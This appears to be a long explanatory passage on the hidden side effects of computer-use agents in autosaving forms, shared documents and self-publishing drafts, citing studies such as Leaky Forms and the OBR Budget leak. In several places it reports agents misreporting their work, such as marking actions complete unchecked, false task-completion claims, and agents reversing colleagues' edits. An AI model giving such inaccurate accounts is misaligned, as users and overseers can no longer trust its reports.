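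An agent can avoid most of this by finishing with one field before doing anything else. If it wants to keep the edit, it presses Tab, waits and checks the result, so that any save follows a deliberate action. If it doesn't, it restores the old text before leaving the field. When the cursor leaves a field, browsers normally report a change only if the text differs from what was there when the cursor entered, so many forms will then send nothing. Forms that save regardless will usually just store the old value again. Restoring the text doesn't help if the form has already saved after a pause.

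### When the text is on the screen but nothing saves it

Tools that fill in a field by program instead of pressing keys can cause the opposite fault. When a person types, the browser sends the page's code an "input" event for each edit and a "change" event when the person leaves the edited field. Pages attach their saving code to these events. If a tool writes 59.00 directly into the field's value, the browser sends neither event, so the saving code never runs. The new price appears on the screen, but the stored price stays at 49.00.

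A screenshot can't show this, so an agent will tend to report the task as done. Some tools send the input event themselves but leave the cursor in the field, which is enough for a debounced form but not for one that saves when the cursor leaves the field. On pages built with a framework such as React, the framework keeps its own copy of the value and may later write the old one back into the field. An agent that is only exploring may think the fault protects the real data, but a later keystroke in the same field can cause the page to save the whole value.

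Shao and colleagues found several related failures. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, dropped spaces when it entered text quickly by program. UI-TARS-desktop typed a WhatsApp message correctly, but its own status window covered the send button and received the click, so the message was never sent. Skyvern, a web agent, marked an action as completed without looking at the page again. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without stopping the agent. The main study covered only open-source agents, as they stood on January 1, 2026, so commercial agents may do better, but a missing event is just as hard for them to notice.

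When the user wants a change, real key presses followed by Tab are the safer way to make it. Reloading the value afterwards shows if they failed.

### Half-finished records

A form that saves as it goes has to store unfinished records. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has left incomplete visa applications behind. Sometimes the first save also uses up a record number. Suppose an agent opens "New invoice" to find out which fields an invoice has, and types a customer's name to make the rest of the form appear. The program saves a draft and gives it the next number, 1043. If the agent leaves, an invoice with a name and no amount stays in the accounts. If it deletes the draft, the next invoice may be 1044, leaving a gap that an accountant has to explain. AutoNumber fields in Access work in much the same way. Access assigns a number when someone starts typing in a new record, and doesn't reuse that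 number if they press Escape.

Checks on the data don't solve the problem. If a form saves while an email address is half-typed and still invalid, it has to store the invalid address, leave that field out, or hold back the whole record until the address is complete. If it stores the address, other people and programs can read a value that the finished form would have rejected. Many test values are also valid. Access displays an error if someone types a word where a number belongs, but a test price of 1 is a valid number.

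Automations make half-finished records more serious, because they turn a temporary value into an email, an approval or a bill. Airtable points out that a rule that starts when a record is created will likely run before a person typing by hand has finished. A rule with conditions on several fields runs as soon as the last condition holds. For example, if a rule sends a quote once a record has a customer and a price, anyone who enters those two before the delivery address sends a quote without the address. An agent that fills in fields from top to bottom may trigger a fault like this that staff have avoided for years because they habitually enter the address first.

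Restoring a value can also trigger the rule again. Airtable's rule runs each time a record comes to match the conditions, so if an agent clears the price and then restores it, the customer may get a second quote. Airtable recommends doing this deliberately to run a rule on records that already matched before somebody switched it on. The user clears one of the relevant fields, then presses Ctrl+Z to undo. Airtable warns that clearing data may affect other automations.

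Airtable suggests adding a checkbox, called something like "Ready", that people tick last and that alone triggers the rule. If there is one, an agent should leave it unticked until the user has approved the complete record. If there isn't, the agent can prepare all the values outside the form and enter them in one go. The record is then incomplete for less time, but a rule can still run before all the values are in.

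### The *Leaky Forms* study

Text typed into a form can also go to companies that the user has never heard of, not just to the service they meant to use. *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) measured how often websites pass on an email address that a visitor has typed but not submitted.

In May and June 2021, the team sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. On each site the browser looked for an email field, following up to ten links if necessary. It typed an address made for that site, with irregular pauses like a person's, and pressed Tab to leave the field. It never submitted a form. The team then searched the outgoing network traffic for the address, including encoded and hashed versions. A hash is a code computed from the address. The same address always gives the same code, so companies can use it to recognise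 one person on many sites.

The main count covers only email addresses sent to trackers, outside companies that follow people for advertising, marketing or statistics. Before anyone submitted a form, 1,844 sites sent the address to a tracker when visited from Frankfurt, and 2,950 did when visited from New York. The browser had found an email field to fill on about 52,000 sites from Frankfurt and 53,000 from New York, so the rates are roughly 3.5% and 5.6%. Among shopping sites visited from New York, the rate was 15.1%.

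The team left out other recipients because they may have good reasons to receive the address, such as checking whether a username is free. The count that includes them is more useful for the simpler question of whether typed text is sent anywhere. It found that 4,395 sites sent the address somewhere when visited from Frankfurt and 5,518 when visited from New York, about 8% and 10% of the sites with a field to fill in.

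Several trackers received the address character by character, so deleting it before leaving the page would not have kept it from them. On 17 sites in the Frankfurt crawl, Facebook's script sent a hash of the address and reported that the visitor had clicked a submit button. The browser had not clicked one, and Senol and colleagues think the script treated clicks on unrelated buttons as submissions. An agent that fills in a form and then closes a pop-up could trigger the same report.

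Refusing consent to tracking made little difference. Among the sites where the browser could operate the consent pop-up, 201 leaked the address when visited from Frankfurt after a refusal, compared with 202 when the browser ignored the pop-up. For visits from New York, the numbers were 199 and 228. Scripts from outside companies also collected passwords on 52 sites, apparently by accident. Yandex was responsible for 50 of these and issued a fix.

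Within six weeks, 88 sites had sent 290 emails to the addresses from the desktop crawls, mostly offering a discount or inviting the supposed visitor back. Taboola, an advertising firm, said in reply to questions that it keeps hashed addresses for up to 13 months. The owners of several sites, including Trello and FiveThirtyEight, said they had not known about the collection, and they ended it.

The figures are probably too low for 2021, because the team could have missed addresses in unfamiliar encodings and fields that took several clicks to reach. They are also five years old, and some of the leaks had stopped by February 2022.

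In the most useful later measurement, Munir and colleagues visited 15,000 sites drawn from the top million, from California, and filled in forms, again without submitting them. On 38.5% of the sites, outside companies had installed code that detects key presses. On at least 3.2%, such code also sent typed text to an outside server, and on 1.1% the text included the email address. Outside companies collected form entries by other means on 14.5% of the sites, mostly by reading the page's contents directly.

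We can't tell from these percentages whether the practice has grown since 2021, because the second study drew on less popular sites, looked for any typed text, and counted harmless recipients such as Google's search box. The second study does confirm that text still leaves many forms before anyone submits them. Part of the reason is commercial. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* that Google and Meta encourage site administrators to set their trackers to collect personal data automatically.

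### Typing personal data and then not submitting

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare delivery dates at ten online shops, and each shop wants an email address before it shows a date. The agent types the user's address into all ten forms and submits none of them. At the 2021 rate for shopping sites visited from New York (15.1%), and assuming the shops are independent, the chance that at least one tracker receives the address is 1 − 0.849¹⁰, or about 80%. The rate may well be different now, but it would have to fall to about 1% for the chance across ten shops to drop to 10%.

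An agent should treat typing personal data into a website as handing it over. It can often learn what information a form requires by reading the labels and required-field markings, without typing anything. If the next step appears only after an address is entered, the agent should ask the user first, unless the user has already agreed to give that site the address. An invented address is a poor substitute because it may belong to somebody, and even if it doesn't, the site may keep a false record.

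Some precautions reduce the harm. Mozilla, Apple and DuckDuckGo offer forwarding email addresses that hide the user's real one. The Brave browser and the uBlock Origin extension block requests to known trackers. The protections built into Safari and Firefox stopped none of the leaks when Senol and colleagues tested them on ten sites. Blocking trackers doesn't stop the site itself from keeping the text.

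If the agent has typed the address and then decides not to submit the form, it can clear the field, but this won't take back any data already sent. Telling the user only "I didn't submit the form" would be true but misleading. The agent should tell the user which site it used, what details it typed there, and that the site or its partners may have received them.

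## Editing shared documents and drafts that publish themselves

A live shared document, such as one in Google Docs, stores each small edit within a fraction of a second, and everyone who has the document open can watch it happen. It has no distinct moment of saving, unlike a form that saves when someone leaves a field.

In a series of posts about its editor, Google (2010) explained that it stores a document as a revision log, a list of every change anyone has made to it. The three basic changes are inserting text, deleting text and styling a range of text. Each edit adds an entry to the end of the log, and the editor displays the document by replaying the log from the beginning. If an agent types "test" and then deletes it, the text looks the same as before, but the log now also contains the insertion and the deletion.

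Live shared editing is close to the opposite of a database transaction, which hides unfinished work until it commits. In *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems*, Ellis and Gibbs (1989) pointed out that databases are designed to give each user the illusion of working alone, while groupware, software in which several people work on the same thing at once, is designed to make each person's actions visible to the others. They also considered locking text while someone edits it, but it isn't clear whether a program should lock the word, the sentence or the paragraph, or when it should release the lock.

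They distinguished response time, which is how long users wait to see their own action, from notification time, which is how long the action takes to reach everyone else's screen. Both have to be short for people to work together comfortably. The notification time is also how long an agent's mistake stays hidden from other users.

### How the program merges simultaneous edits

Each person's device keeps its own copy of the document and applies that person's edits immediately, so the copies briefly differ. In an example from Gentle and Kleppmann's *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* (2024), two people have the text "Helo". At the same moment, one inserts another "l" at position 3 and the other inserts an exclamation mark at position 4, counting from 0.

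| Step | First person's copy | Second person's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Helo | Helo |
| Each applies their own edit | Hello | Helo! |
| Each applies the other's edit as sent | Hell!o | Hello! |
| The first person's copy moves the "!" to position 5 instead | Hello! | Hello! |

The method in the last row is operational transformation, which Ellis and Gibbs introduced. Before a device applies an edit from elsewhere, it adjusts the edit's position to allow for changes that the sender had not yet seen. If the incoming insertion has position *p*, and the device has already inserted one character at position *q*, the new position is

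*p*′ = *p* + 1 if *q* < *p*, and *p*′ = *p* if *q* > *p*.

Here *p* is 4 and *q* is 3, so the exclamation mark goes to position 5. If both people insert at the same position, the program needs a tie-breaking rule that gives the same order on every device. If two people delete the same letter at once, running both deletions as sent would remove two letters, so Ellis and Gibbs treated the second deletion as redundant. Later researchers found a case in which the original algorithm left the copies different, and corrected versions followed. Google Docs, Microsoft Office and Overleaf all use operational transformation today, according to Gentle and Kleppmann.

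Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) avoid adjusting positions by giving each character a permanent identifier. An insertion refers to neighbouring characters, so the exclamation mark goes after the "o" wherever the "o" has moved. Storing the identifiers takes memory, and some CRDTs also keep those of deleted characters. In Gentle and Kleppmann's tests, even the best CRDTs used more than ten times as much memory as operational transformation. Their algorithm, Eg-walker, builds a CRDT only while it merges simultaneous edits. It keeps the full editing history on every collaborator's device, including any test sentence that an agent types and then deletes.

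Both methods aim for convergence, meaning everyone ends up with the same text once all the edits have arrived. That text may still make no sense, for example if one person rewrites the first half of a sentence while another rewrites the second.

Convergence also doesn't protect against an agent's most likely mistake. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot of a price list, decides to delete the third line, and needs four seconds to choose where to click. In that time a colleague adds a line at the top, which moves the other lines down, so the agent clicks on what used to be the second line. Operational transformation corrects for the fraction of a second in which two copies of the document differ, but here the agent's copy was up to date and only its screenshot was old. The server receives an ordinary deletion of the wrong line and passes it on to everyone. To avoid this, an agent should find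 the line by its text immediately before changing it, and check what it has selected before pressing Delete.

### What collaborators see, and when

Google (2010) advertised that up to 50 people could edit a document at once and see each other's changes character by character. In its post on how the browser and server communicate, Google (2010) explained that the browser sends the first change immediately, then holds later ones until the server acknowledges the first.

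If the acknowledgement takes 200 milliseconds (ms) and an agent types ten characters at 50 ms intervals, the editor sends the first character immediately, the next four together at 200 ms, another four at 400 ms and the last at 600 ms. A debounced form with a 500 ms wait would send nothing until 950 ms. Google may have changed the details since, but colleagues can usually see a mistake before the agent takes its next screenshot.

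Working offline only delays changes to a shared document, because the device queues the edits and sends them when it reconnects. An agent that disconnects to experiment will therefore still change the document unless it restores the text or discards the queue before reconnecting. The delay can also make the result worse, because colleagues keep making changes that the agent can't see, and all its edits then arrive at once.

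Operational transformation is slow at merging long stretches of separate work because it has to adjust each person's edits for all of the other person's. If two people make *n* edits each, the work grows at least with *n*², so a thousand edits each means about a million adjustments. In Gentle and Kleppmann's tests, one real document took an hour to merge this way and 24 ms with Eg-walker.

### What an edit can set off outside the text

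An edit to a shared file can notify other people. In many editors, typing an @ sign opens a list of colleagues, and an agent exploring the list may press Enter and pick the first name. In a Google Docs comment, the email goes out only when the writer posts the comment, which is an explicit commit. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, naming a person in the page itself is enough to notify them. If the agent then deletes the name, the colleague may open the page and find no reason for the notification.

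In Google Sheets, an edit trigger can run a script whenever someone edits a cell. The simplest kind can't do anything that needs authorization, such as sending an email, but an "installable" trigger, which somebody has set up and authorized, can. Edit triggers run when someone edits the spreadsheet itself, but not when another program writes values through Google's API. So an agent that clicks and types can start scripts that would not run if it wrote the same value through the API. Typing a test value and then clearing the cell counts as two edits and can run the script twice.

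Other files may also depend on the cell. The IMPORTRANGE formula copies cells from one Google spreadsheet into another and refreshes them automatically, so a test figure in a regional budget can change the total in a head-office file that the agent never opened. A linked chart copied from Google Sheets into a presentation keeps its old values until someone clicks Update. If a colleague does that while the test figure is in the cell, the chart stays wrong even after the agent restores the original figure.

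An action that doesn't look like sharing can change who has access to a file. Moving a file into a shared Google Drive folder normally gives the folder's members access to it. Adding a person to a file emails them unless the user unticks the notification box. An agent that picks "Anyone with the link" to see what other options appear may have opened the file to strangers. The agent can restrict access again, but it can't recall a copy somebody has already downloaded.

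People also act on unfinished text. Suppose a shared page for a technical team reads "Do not restart the server before Friday", and a user asks an agent to make it more polite. The agent deletes "Do not" and takes a screenshot before typing anything else. For several seconds, anyone who opens the page sees an instruction to restart the server before Friday. Longer rewrites leave text incomplete for longer, and a 200-character paragraph typed at 50 ms per character takes ten seconds. The agent can avoid most of this by writing the new sentence somewhere private, then pasting it over the whole old one.

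An edit can also start another AI agent. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) describes an experimental editor in which a team can give its agents standing tasks. A task can run two minutes after the last activity, after edits by several people, or when someone clicks Save. It can also run every five minutes once somebody has opened the document, or when the last person leaves. In an editor like this, opening a document just to read it can start a task, and so can closing it.

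### Safer ways of working in a shared document

An agent that only needs to look should switch to a read-only mode if there is one, such as Viewing in Google Docs, where stray keystrokes do not change the text. To propose a change, it can use suggestions, comments or a private draft. These all protect the main text, but none is completely private.

| Way of working | What it protects | What it still exposes |
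|---|---|---|
| Viewing | The text | The visitor's name or picture, if the editor shows who is present |
| Suggesting | The accepted text | The suggested words, as the agent types them, and possibly an email to the owner |
| Commenting | The text | The comment, once posted, and emails to the people it names |
| Private draft or branch | The main version | The draft, to anyone who has access to it, and the main version after a merge |

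In suggesting mode, the editor marks insertions and deletions in colour, and someone with editing rights accepts or rejects them. If an agent leaves a test suggestion behind, it can still enter the text later, when a colleague accepts all the suggestions without reading each one. In Google Docs, renaming the file or changing its sharing settings takes effect as usual, even in suggesting mode. The same keystrokes change the real text in editing mode, so an agent should recheck the mode indicator whenever it reloads the page.

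Posting a comment takes a separate button press, so the agent can first take a screenshot and check which names the comment contains.

A branch is a separate version of a document that its author can later merge into the main one. Programmers have worked this way for decades, but few writing programs offer it. *Towards universal version control with Patchwork*, by a researcher at the independent lab Ink & Switch, praises suggesting mode for tentative edits but criticizes it for not letting writers branch and merge whole documents. Ink & Switch describes a prototype, Patchwork, in which a writer can also create a branch after making edits. Hovering over the option shows which of the session's edits would move out of the main version. This is a good way to clean up after an agent has typed in the wrong place, but colleagues may already have read the edits. Few agents will find this feature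 in the programs they operate, so duplicating the file is often the nearest substitute.

### People who dislike being watched

Ink & Switch had worked on private drafts before Patchwork. *Upwelling* (McKelvey, Jenson and colleagues, 2023) found that live editing in programs such as Google Docs can cause stress when writers feel that their co-authors are watching. The team's experimental editor let people write together when they wanted to, and otherwise work on drafts that nobody else saw until the author was ready. Ink & Switch calls this "creative privacy". The team designed the editor for professional non-fiction writers, including people in newsrooms, who also need to review changes carefully, so the same needs may not apply to people who share a shopping list.

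An AI agent can cause the same discomfort. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones with help from an agent based on GPT-4o. Each person used one of three versions for the main task, with 16 people per version, then briefly tried the other two. In the first version, the agent made suggestions only when the writer pressed a button. In the second, suggestions appeared while the person was writing. The third added a cursor that moved through the text and typed each suggestion one character at a time.

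The agent's cursor helped some writers. One used it to see which section the agent was working on and wrote in another. But it distracted people and made some feel that the agent was monitoring them. One participant paused mid-sentence to see what the agent would do. So an agent can interrupt a colleague by moving its cursor through their paragraph, even if it doesn't edit the text.

The cursor's movements were also partly for show, since Yin and colleagues programmed it to fidget and jump like a person's while the model received the whole text at once. A computer-use agent's cursor does mark where its next keystroke will land, but it is usually just as misleading about who is present, because an agent working in its user's account normally appears under the user's name. Colleagues will therefore probably blame the user for any odd edits.

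Before building the editor, Yin and colleagues watched eight fellow researchers act as the second editor of an essay. Most avoided changing the writer's text directly out of politeness, so the team limited the agent to suggestions and comments. This is also a reasonable default for an agent working in someone else's document, unless the user has asked for direct changes.

### AI agents in teams' documents

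Lehmann and colleagues made a similar choice for a similar reason. Their agents answered in comments and never edited the text, and a person had to insert each suggestion. Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week, on real projects or on an essay about AI.

The teams rarely let agents act unprompted. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people created 67 tasks, and only seven had an automatic trigger. One participant said that people are "always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents". Another hated the idea of an agent working while nobody was there. Seven of the 30 did not feel in control of the text, even though the agents could not change it themselves. Some participants may not have understood this restriction or may have been thinking of the tools they normally use. Either way, an agent's operator should not expect a technical limit to reassure colleagues who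 haven't heard about it.

Agents running tasks wrote 376 of the 468 comments, and some users felt overwhelmed and ignored them. Teams accepted 136 suggestions that answered a person's comment, but only 16 from comments that an agent had started. One participant didn't notice the result of an automatic task until later. The participants were mostly university staff and students, and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. A better model might write comments that people want to read, but they would still fill a page that other people have to use.

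Other researchers let agents edit directly. In *CoWriter* (2026), an agent and a person edit the same document at the same time. Yjs, a CRDT library that Lehmann and colleagues also used, merges their changes. The person can open a view that compares the text before and after the agent's edits, which makes the changes easier to find, but only after they have reached the document.

Merging also doesn't ensure that an agent has understood a colleague's edit. In the two studies behind *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), designers shared a canvas with an agent. When they changed something while the agent was working, the agent sometimes misread or reversed the change, which discouraged them from stepping in again. A likely cause is that an agent plans from one view of the canvas and carries out the plan after the canvas has changed. An agent can reduce the risk by re-reading the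 part it is about to edit and replacing as little as possible. If it replaces a whole paragraph to correct one word, it may erase a sentence somebody just added.

Agents may soon also respond to each other's accidental edits. *DocuTeam* (2026), a study of several agents working around one document, suggests that agents could infer changing intentions and priorities from people's edits and annotations. In such a system, if one agent added a heading as a test, another might take it as a sign that the user wants a new section and start writing it.

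### Drafts that become public without a publish step

The edits discussed so far are visible only to people with access to the document. Some systems publish edits to the whole internet, and the editing screen may look the same.

Google Docs has a "Publish to web" option that creates a public page from a document. Once someone has chosen it, edits to the document reach the public page automatically, usually within a few minutes. The avatars at the top of the editor show who has the document open, but not who is reading the public page. An agent that opens a two-year-old document called "FAQ draft" may be looking at the text of a company's live help page.

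A scheduled post goes public at a set time with whatever text the system has stored by then. Suppose a user asks an agent on Sunday what formatting options the company's blog offers, and the agent opens Monday's announcement and types a test sentence. If the program saves the sentence, it will appear in public on Monday morning with no further action. If the agent checked the public site on Sunday evening, it would see no change.

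Some websites are built from files in a repository, which stores every version of each file. GitHub Pages, for instance, can rebuild a site whenever someone saves a change to the branch it is published from. The button that saves the change is labeled "Commit changes", with no mention of publishing. Services such as Netlify can also build a preview of a proposed change at its own address. Anyone with the address can usually open the preview unless the site's owner has restricted it.

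Uploaded files are easy to overlook because people tend to think of them as part of the page. In WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, a picture or PDF can have a public address while the page it is meant for is still a draft. Anyone who guesses the address can open the file, even if nothing links to it yet.

### The early release of the UK's Budget forecast

On 26 November 2025, the British government's tax and spending plans became available about two hours early in the *Economic and Fiscal Outlook*. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the British economy and public finances, publishes this document with each Budget. Because the plans it reveals can move markets, the OBR waits until the Chancellor, the finance minister, has finished speaking. People, not an AI agent, made the choices that led to the mistake.

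The first investigation produced the OBR's *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025) within days. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, then examined logs that the first team didn't have. Its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), gives the fullest account.

The OBR's website ran on WordPress with a plugin called Download Monitor. By default, every request for a file goes through the plugin, which can refuse it until a set time, but people have to download a PDF before they can read it. An option called "Redirect to file" lets them read it in the browser by exposing the file's real address. The plugin's documentation warns that people can then bypass Download Monitor altogether. The OBR's site had the option on, and the folder containing the files was open to everyone.

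WordPress hides scheduled content by checking who is requesting it, as Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC and adviser to the first investigation, explained in comments quoted in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*. The exposed PDF had no such check. It was protected only because outsiders did not know its address, which followed the same pattern as the addresses of earlier forecasts.

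| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November, 15:22 | Someone first requests the file at its expected address. It isn't there yet |
| 26 November, 11:30–11:35 | A web developer uploads the documents to what everyone involved believes is a private draft area |
| 11:35:17 | The first visitor downloads the whole forecast |
| 11:41 | Reuters publishes an alert with figures from it |
| 11:43 | A journalist tells the OBR |
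| 11:53 | Staff try to take down the file, but heavy traffic slows the site |
| 12:00:54 | The site gets password protection, which doesn't seem to block access to the file |
| 12:07 | The developer renames the file |
| 12:34 | The Chancellor starts the Budget speech |
| 13:38 | The speech ends, when the forecast was due to appear |
| 16:16 | The last stored copy reaches a visitor from the early release |

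Before the upload, the site received 534 unsuccessful requests for the file. Of these, 520 appeared to come from the same browser software, at intervals of 60 to 90 seconds while it was active. NCSC considers it highly likely that a program made them. A program that checks every 60 to 90 seconds will find a new file after 30 to 45 seconds on average, so the developer had almost no chance of noticing the problem first. Repeatedly requesting a public address doesn't require a break-in, and neither investigation found evidence of hostile cyber activity.

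At the time of the Reuters alert, the logs showed only 13 successful downloads. By 12:07 there had been 20,547 full downloads, nearly 800 a minute since the alert. Two of the first 13 were previews that Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp had made automatically after someone pasted the link into a message. If an agent pastes a draft's address into a chat to ask whether it has the right file, the chat program may fetch a copy in the same way.

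After the developer took the forecast off the site by renaming the file, visitors could still get it from Cloudflare, a service that stores copies of web pages around the world so they load faster. They downloaded it another 1,869 times this way, but only 128 of those downloads came after 13:00.

The copies also explain why the first investigation counted only 43 downloads. With the logs from the copying service, NCSC counted at least 24,701. It estimated that roughly 14,000 or more people had the forecast before the speech ended, though this number is uncertain because one person can use several devices and several people can share a connection. The estimate also leaves out anyone who received the PDF by email. Someone who checks only the website's own log after an accidental publication could therefore underestimate the audience by a factor of several hundred.

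It had also happened before without anyone noticing. The first investigation found one early download of the March 2025 forecast, but NCSC found 16. The logs for earlier forecasts no longer existed. So the fact that a procedure has worked many times is weak evidence that a draft area is private, because people may not notice a leak that nobody exploits.

OBR officials told the UK Parliament that the release had been "hugely disruptive" to Prime Minister's questions and the Budget speech. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. According to Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle*, a minister told MPs that the problem was not simply that someone pressed the publication button too early. The developer had uploaded everything without publishing anything, so an instruction to do that would not have prevented the release.

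The NCSC considered it too risky to rely on turning off "Redirect to file", because a software fault or another wrong setting could still expose a later forecast. It recommended publishing on the government's own site, GOV.UK, which has built-in scheduled publication. The OBR adopted an interim arrangement that uses both GOV.UK and its own website (*Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error*, 2026).

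Before uploading a confidential file, an agent can test the draft area with a blank PDF. If the PDF opens in a browser window that isn't signed in to the site, the draft area is public. Testing with the real file would be a mistake, because opening it this way could leave a copy on a service like Cloudflare.

### Before the first keystroke

Three questions cover most of the risks in shared and self-publishing documents. An agent can usually answer them by reading menus and settings.

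1. **Who can see this?** Read the sharing settings, including those of the folder, and check whether anyone has published the document to the web or scheduled it. For an uploaded file, find out whether its address works without signing in.
2. **What is linked to it?** Look for other spreadsheets, charts, presentations or web pages that take their contents from this one. The file itself often doesn't list them, so the user may be the only source.
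3. **What runs when it changes?** Look for scripts, automations, notification rules, site rebuilds and other agents. Check whether opening or closing the document can start any of them.

If an answer is missing and the task requires an edit, the agent should ask the user before typing.

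## Checking whether an action has changed stored data

Sometimes an agent flips a switch or types in a field before it knows whether the page saves automatically. The screen often looks the same either way, so the agent has to find out afterwards whether the stored data has changed. It can use five checks, which the table lists from the easiest to the most conclusive.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | False alarms |
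|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the screen | The page reports a save | Silent saves, and messages that vanish before the next screenshot | Messages about another edit, or messages that appear before the server has stored anything |
| Comparing the screen or page structure before and after | Which controls and text changed on the screen | Saves that change nothing visible | Clocks, animations and unsaved edits |
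| Network requests | The page sent something to a server | Delayed saves, and saves through ordinary links | Visitor statistics, searches and other requests that change no records |
| Version history or activity log | Who changed what, and when | Anything the program doesn't log | Changes by the user or an automation under the same account |
| Re-reading in a fresh session | The value the system now keeps | Downstream effects, and changes that somebody has already reversed | A colleague's change to the same field |

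A positive result from a quick check is often enough to act on. If "Saved" appears just after the agent flips a switch, the agent should assume that the change reached the server. A negative result is much weaker evidence because the first three checks miss many saves, so the agent should re-read the data before it tells a user that nothing changed.

### What to record before acting

Most of these checks require a record of the earlier state. For example, an agent might click the "Weekly summary for everyone" switch, reload the page and find the switch on. If the agent didn't note the earlier position, it can't tell whether it turned the summary on or clicked twice by mistake, leaving it on as before.

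Before trying out a control, the agent should record its value and the values around it, since flipping one switch can turn another off. It should also record the time of the last change, if the page shows one, and the newest entry in any activity log. For a long form, copied text is better than a screenshot, which shows only the visible part of the page.

Some values, such as a visitor count or the number of items in stock, change even when the agent does nothing. An agent can find these by reading the page twice, a minute apart, before it takes any action. If a value differs between the two readings, a later change in it is weak evidence that the agent caused the change.

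### Messages that vanish before the next screenshot

Many pages display "Saved" for only a few seconds, so an agent that relies on screenshots can miss it. Suppose a page saves 0.7 seconds after a click and shows the message for three seconds. A screenshot at 0.5 seconds comes too early. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average gap of 6.5 seconds between a screenshot and the next action. At that speed, the agent would take its next screenshot about 7.5 seconds after the click, almost four seconds after the message disappeared. To see the message, the model would have to choose its next action in under three seconds.

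In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present DynamicGUIBench, a test with 149 tasks in ten applications. In each task, something important can happen between two screenshots. A dialog may interrupt the work, a list may change order, or the agent may need to remember a recent selection that the screen no longer shows. In some tasks the cue is a brief piece of text or a moment in a video.

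In one example, a "Cache Error" prompt appears after the agent clicks Login and disappears before the next screenshot. An ordinary agent misses it and keeps clicking Login. The team's agent, DynamicUI, works from a video recording of the screen. It groups similar frames, captions a typical frame from each group, and has a model score each frame's relevance to the task. If no frame scores highly enough, it doubles the number of groups and tries again. DynamicUI finds the prompt, clicks Refresh and finishes the task.

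DynamicGUIBench's examples are mostly errors and instructions that an agent needs to complete its work, so the test doesn't measure how often agents miss a "Saved" message. Agents would miss that message for the same reason, though, and might respond the same way. An agent that sees no result from flipping a switch may flip it again, and on a page that saves automatically, each flip changes real data.

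Recording video uses a lot of resources. Taking three or four screenshots in the first few seconds after an action uses fewer. In a browser, the program around the model can also log any text that appears and disappears. Developers often mark status messages so that screen readers announce them, which makes them easier to pick out from other changes.

The save message can also be wrong. Some pages display it as soon as the user acts, before the server has answered, and it may refer to an earlier edit in another field. Even so, *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a comparison of agents that use screens with agents that type commands, found that screen-using agents often relied on visible feedback and stopped without confirming that the program had kept their changes.

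### Comparing two screenshots

A program can compare screenshots taken before and after an action, pixel by pixel. The main difficulty is choosing how large a change must be to count.

Ignoring small differences between screenshots can cause an agent to miss a flipped switch. Xu's paper includes a detector that runs just before a click to make sure that an attacker hasn't altered the screen since the agent's last screenshot. It checks a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click separately, but it ignores changes across the whole screen unless they affect more than 0.2% of the pixels. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is 4,147 pixels. A switch of 44 by 24 pixels covers only 1,056, or about 0.05% of the screen. Anyone who reused the 0.2% threshold to look for the effects of an action would therefore miss a switch that flipped elsewhere on the page, even if every pixel in it changed.

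Lowering the threshold creates false alarms. In Xu's measurements, a blinking cursor, the clock and other background activity changed up to about 0.05% of the pixels each second, about as many as the switch takes up. Checking only the 160-pixel square around the click works better, because the switch fills about 4% of it. But the program then needs another way to notice a second switch turning off further down the page.

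Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Coati*, describe a phone agent that counts any change on or beside the control it touched, even one as small as a switch's knob moving. This is a sensible way to check that a tap worked, but it can't show that the new setting has been saved, since a flipped switch looks the same whether or not the page has stored it.

Another problem is that AI models misread what changed. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, studied an agent that asks a model to compare screenshots after each action and decide whether it succeeded. Human reviewers traced 61 of the agent's 223 failed runs to this checking step. The model had misread the changes in 43 of them and drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading in the other 18. Spreadsheets were especially hard, with the checking step causing 23 of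 the 37 failures in LibreOffice Calc.

The team improved the checker by having it describe what changed before judging whether the action succeeded. Ordinary image-comparison code first draws numbered boxes around everything that changed. The model then describes each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as the clock. During this step, it is given the click's location but not the agent's goal, so that the goal doesn't bias what it reports. With this method, the checker caused 27 of 199 failures. It could still discard a small "Saved" message in a distant corner as noise.

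The instructions for such checkers can also be wrong for pages that save silently. *EchoPath* (2026) describes an agent that stores and replays successful sequences of actions. Its checker is instructed to label a step "blocked" when the screen is unchanged, which works for a click that missed its target. But if a form saves a field when the cursor leaves it and shows no change, the checker would report that the step had no effect, and the agent might repeat it.

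Checkers like these test whether an action did what the agent intended. If an agent flips the summary switch to see what appears underneath, the two menus appear and the step counts as a success. The checker doesn't test whether the flip had other effects, such as changing stored data.

Coati has an additional check before commits, but it covers only controls with labels such as "submit", "save", "send" or "pay", and deliberately leaves out switches. Ying and colleagues also have a model audit the agent's claim to have finished, using screens from each app it visited. Without Coati's checks, 9 of 112 claims (8.0%) were false, compared with 16 of 299 (5.4%) with them. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the audit can't run, the agent usefully reports the task as "unverified" instead of assuming success.

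### Tools that report which fields changed

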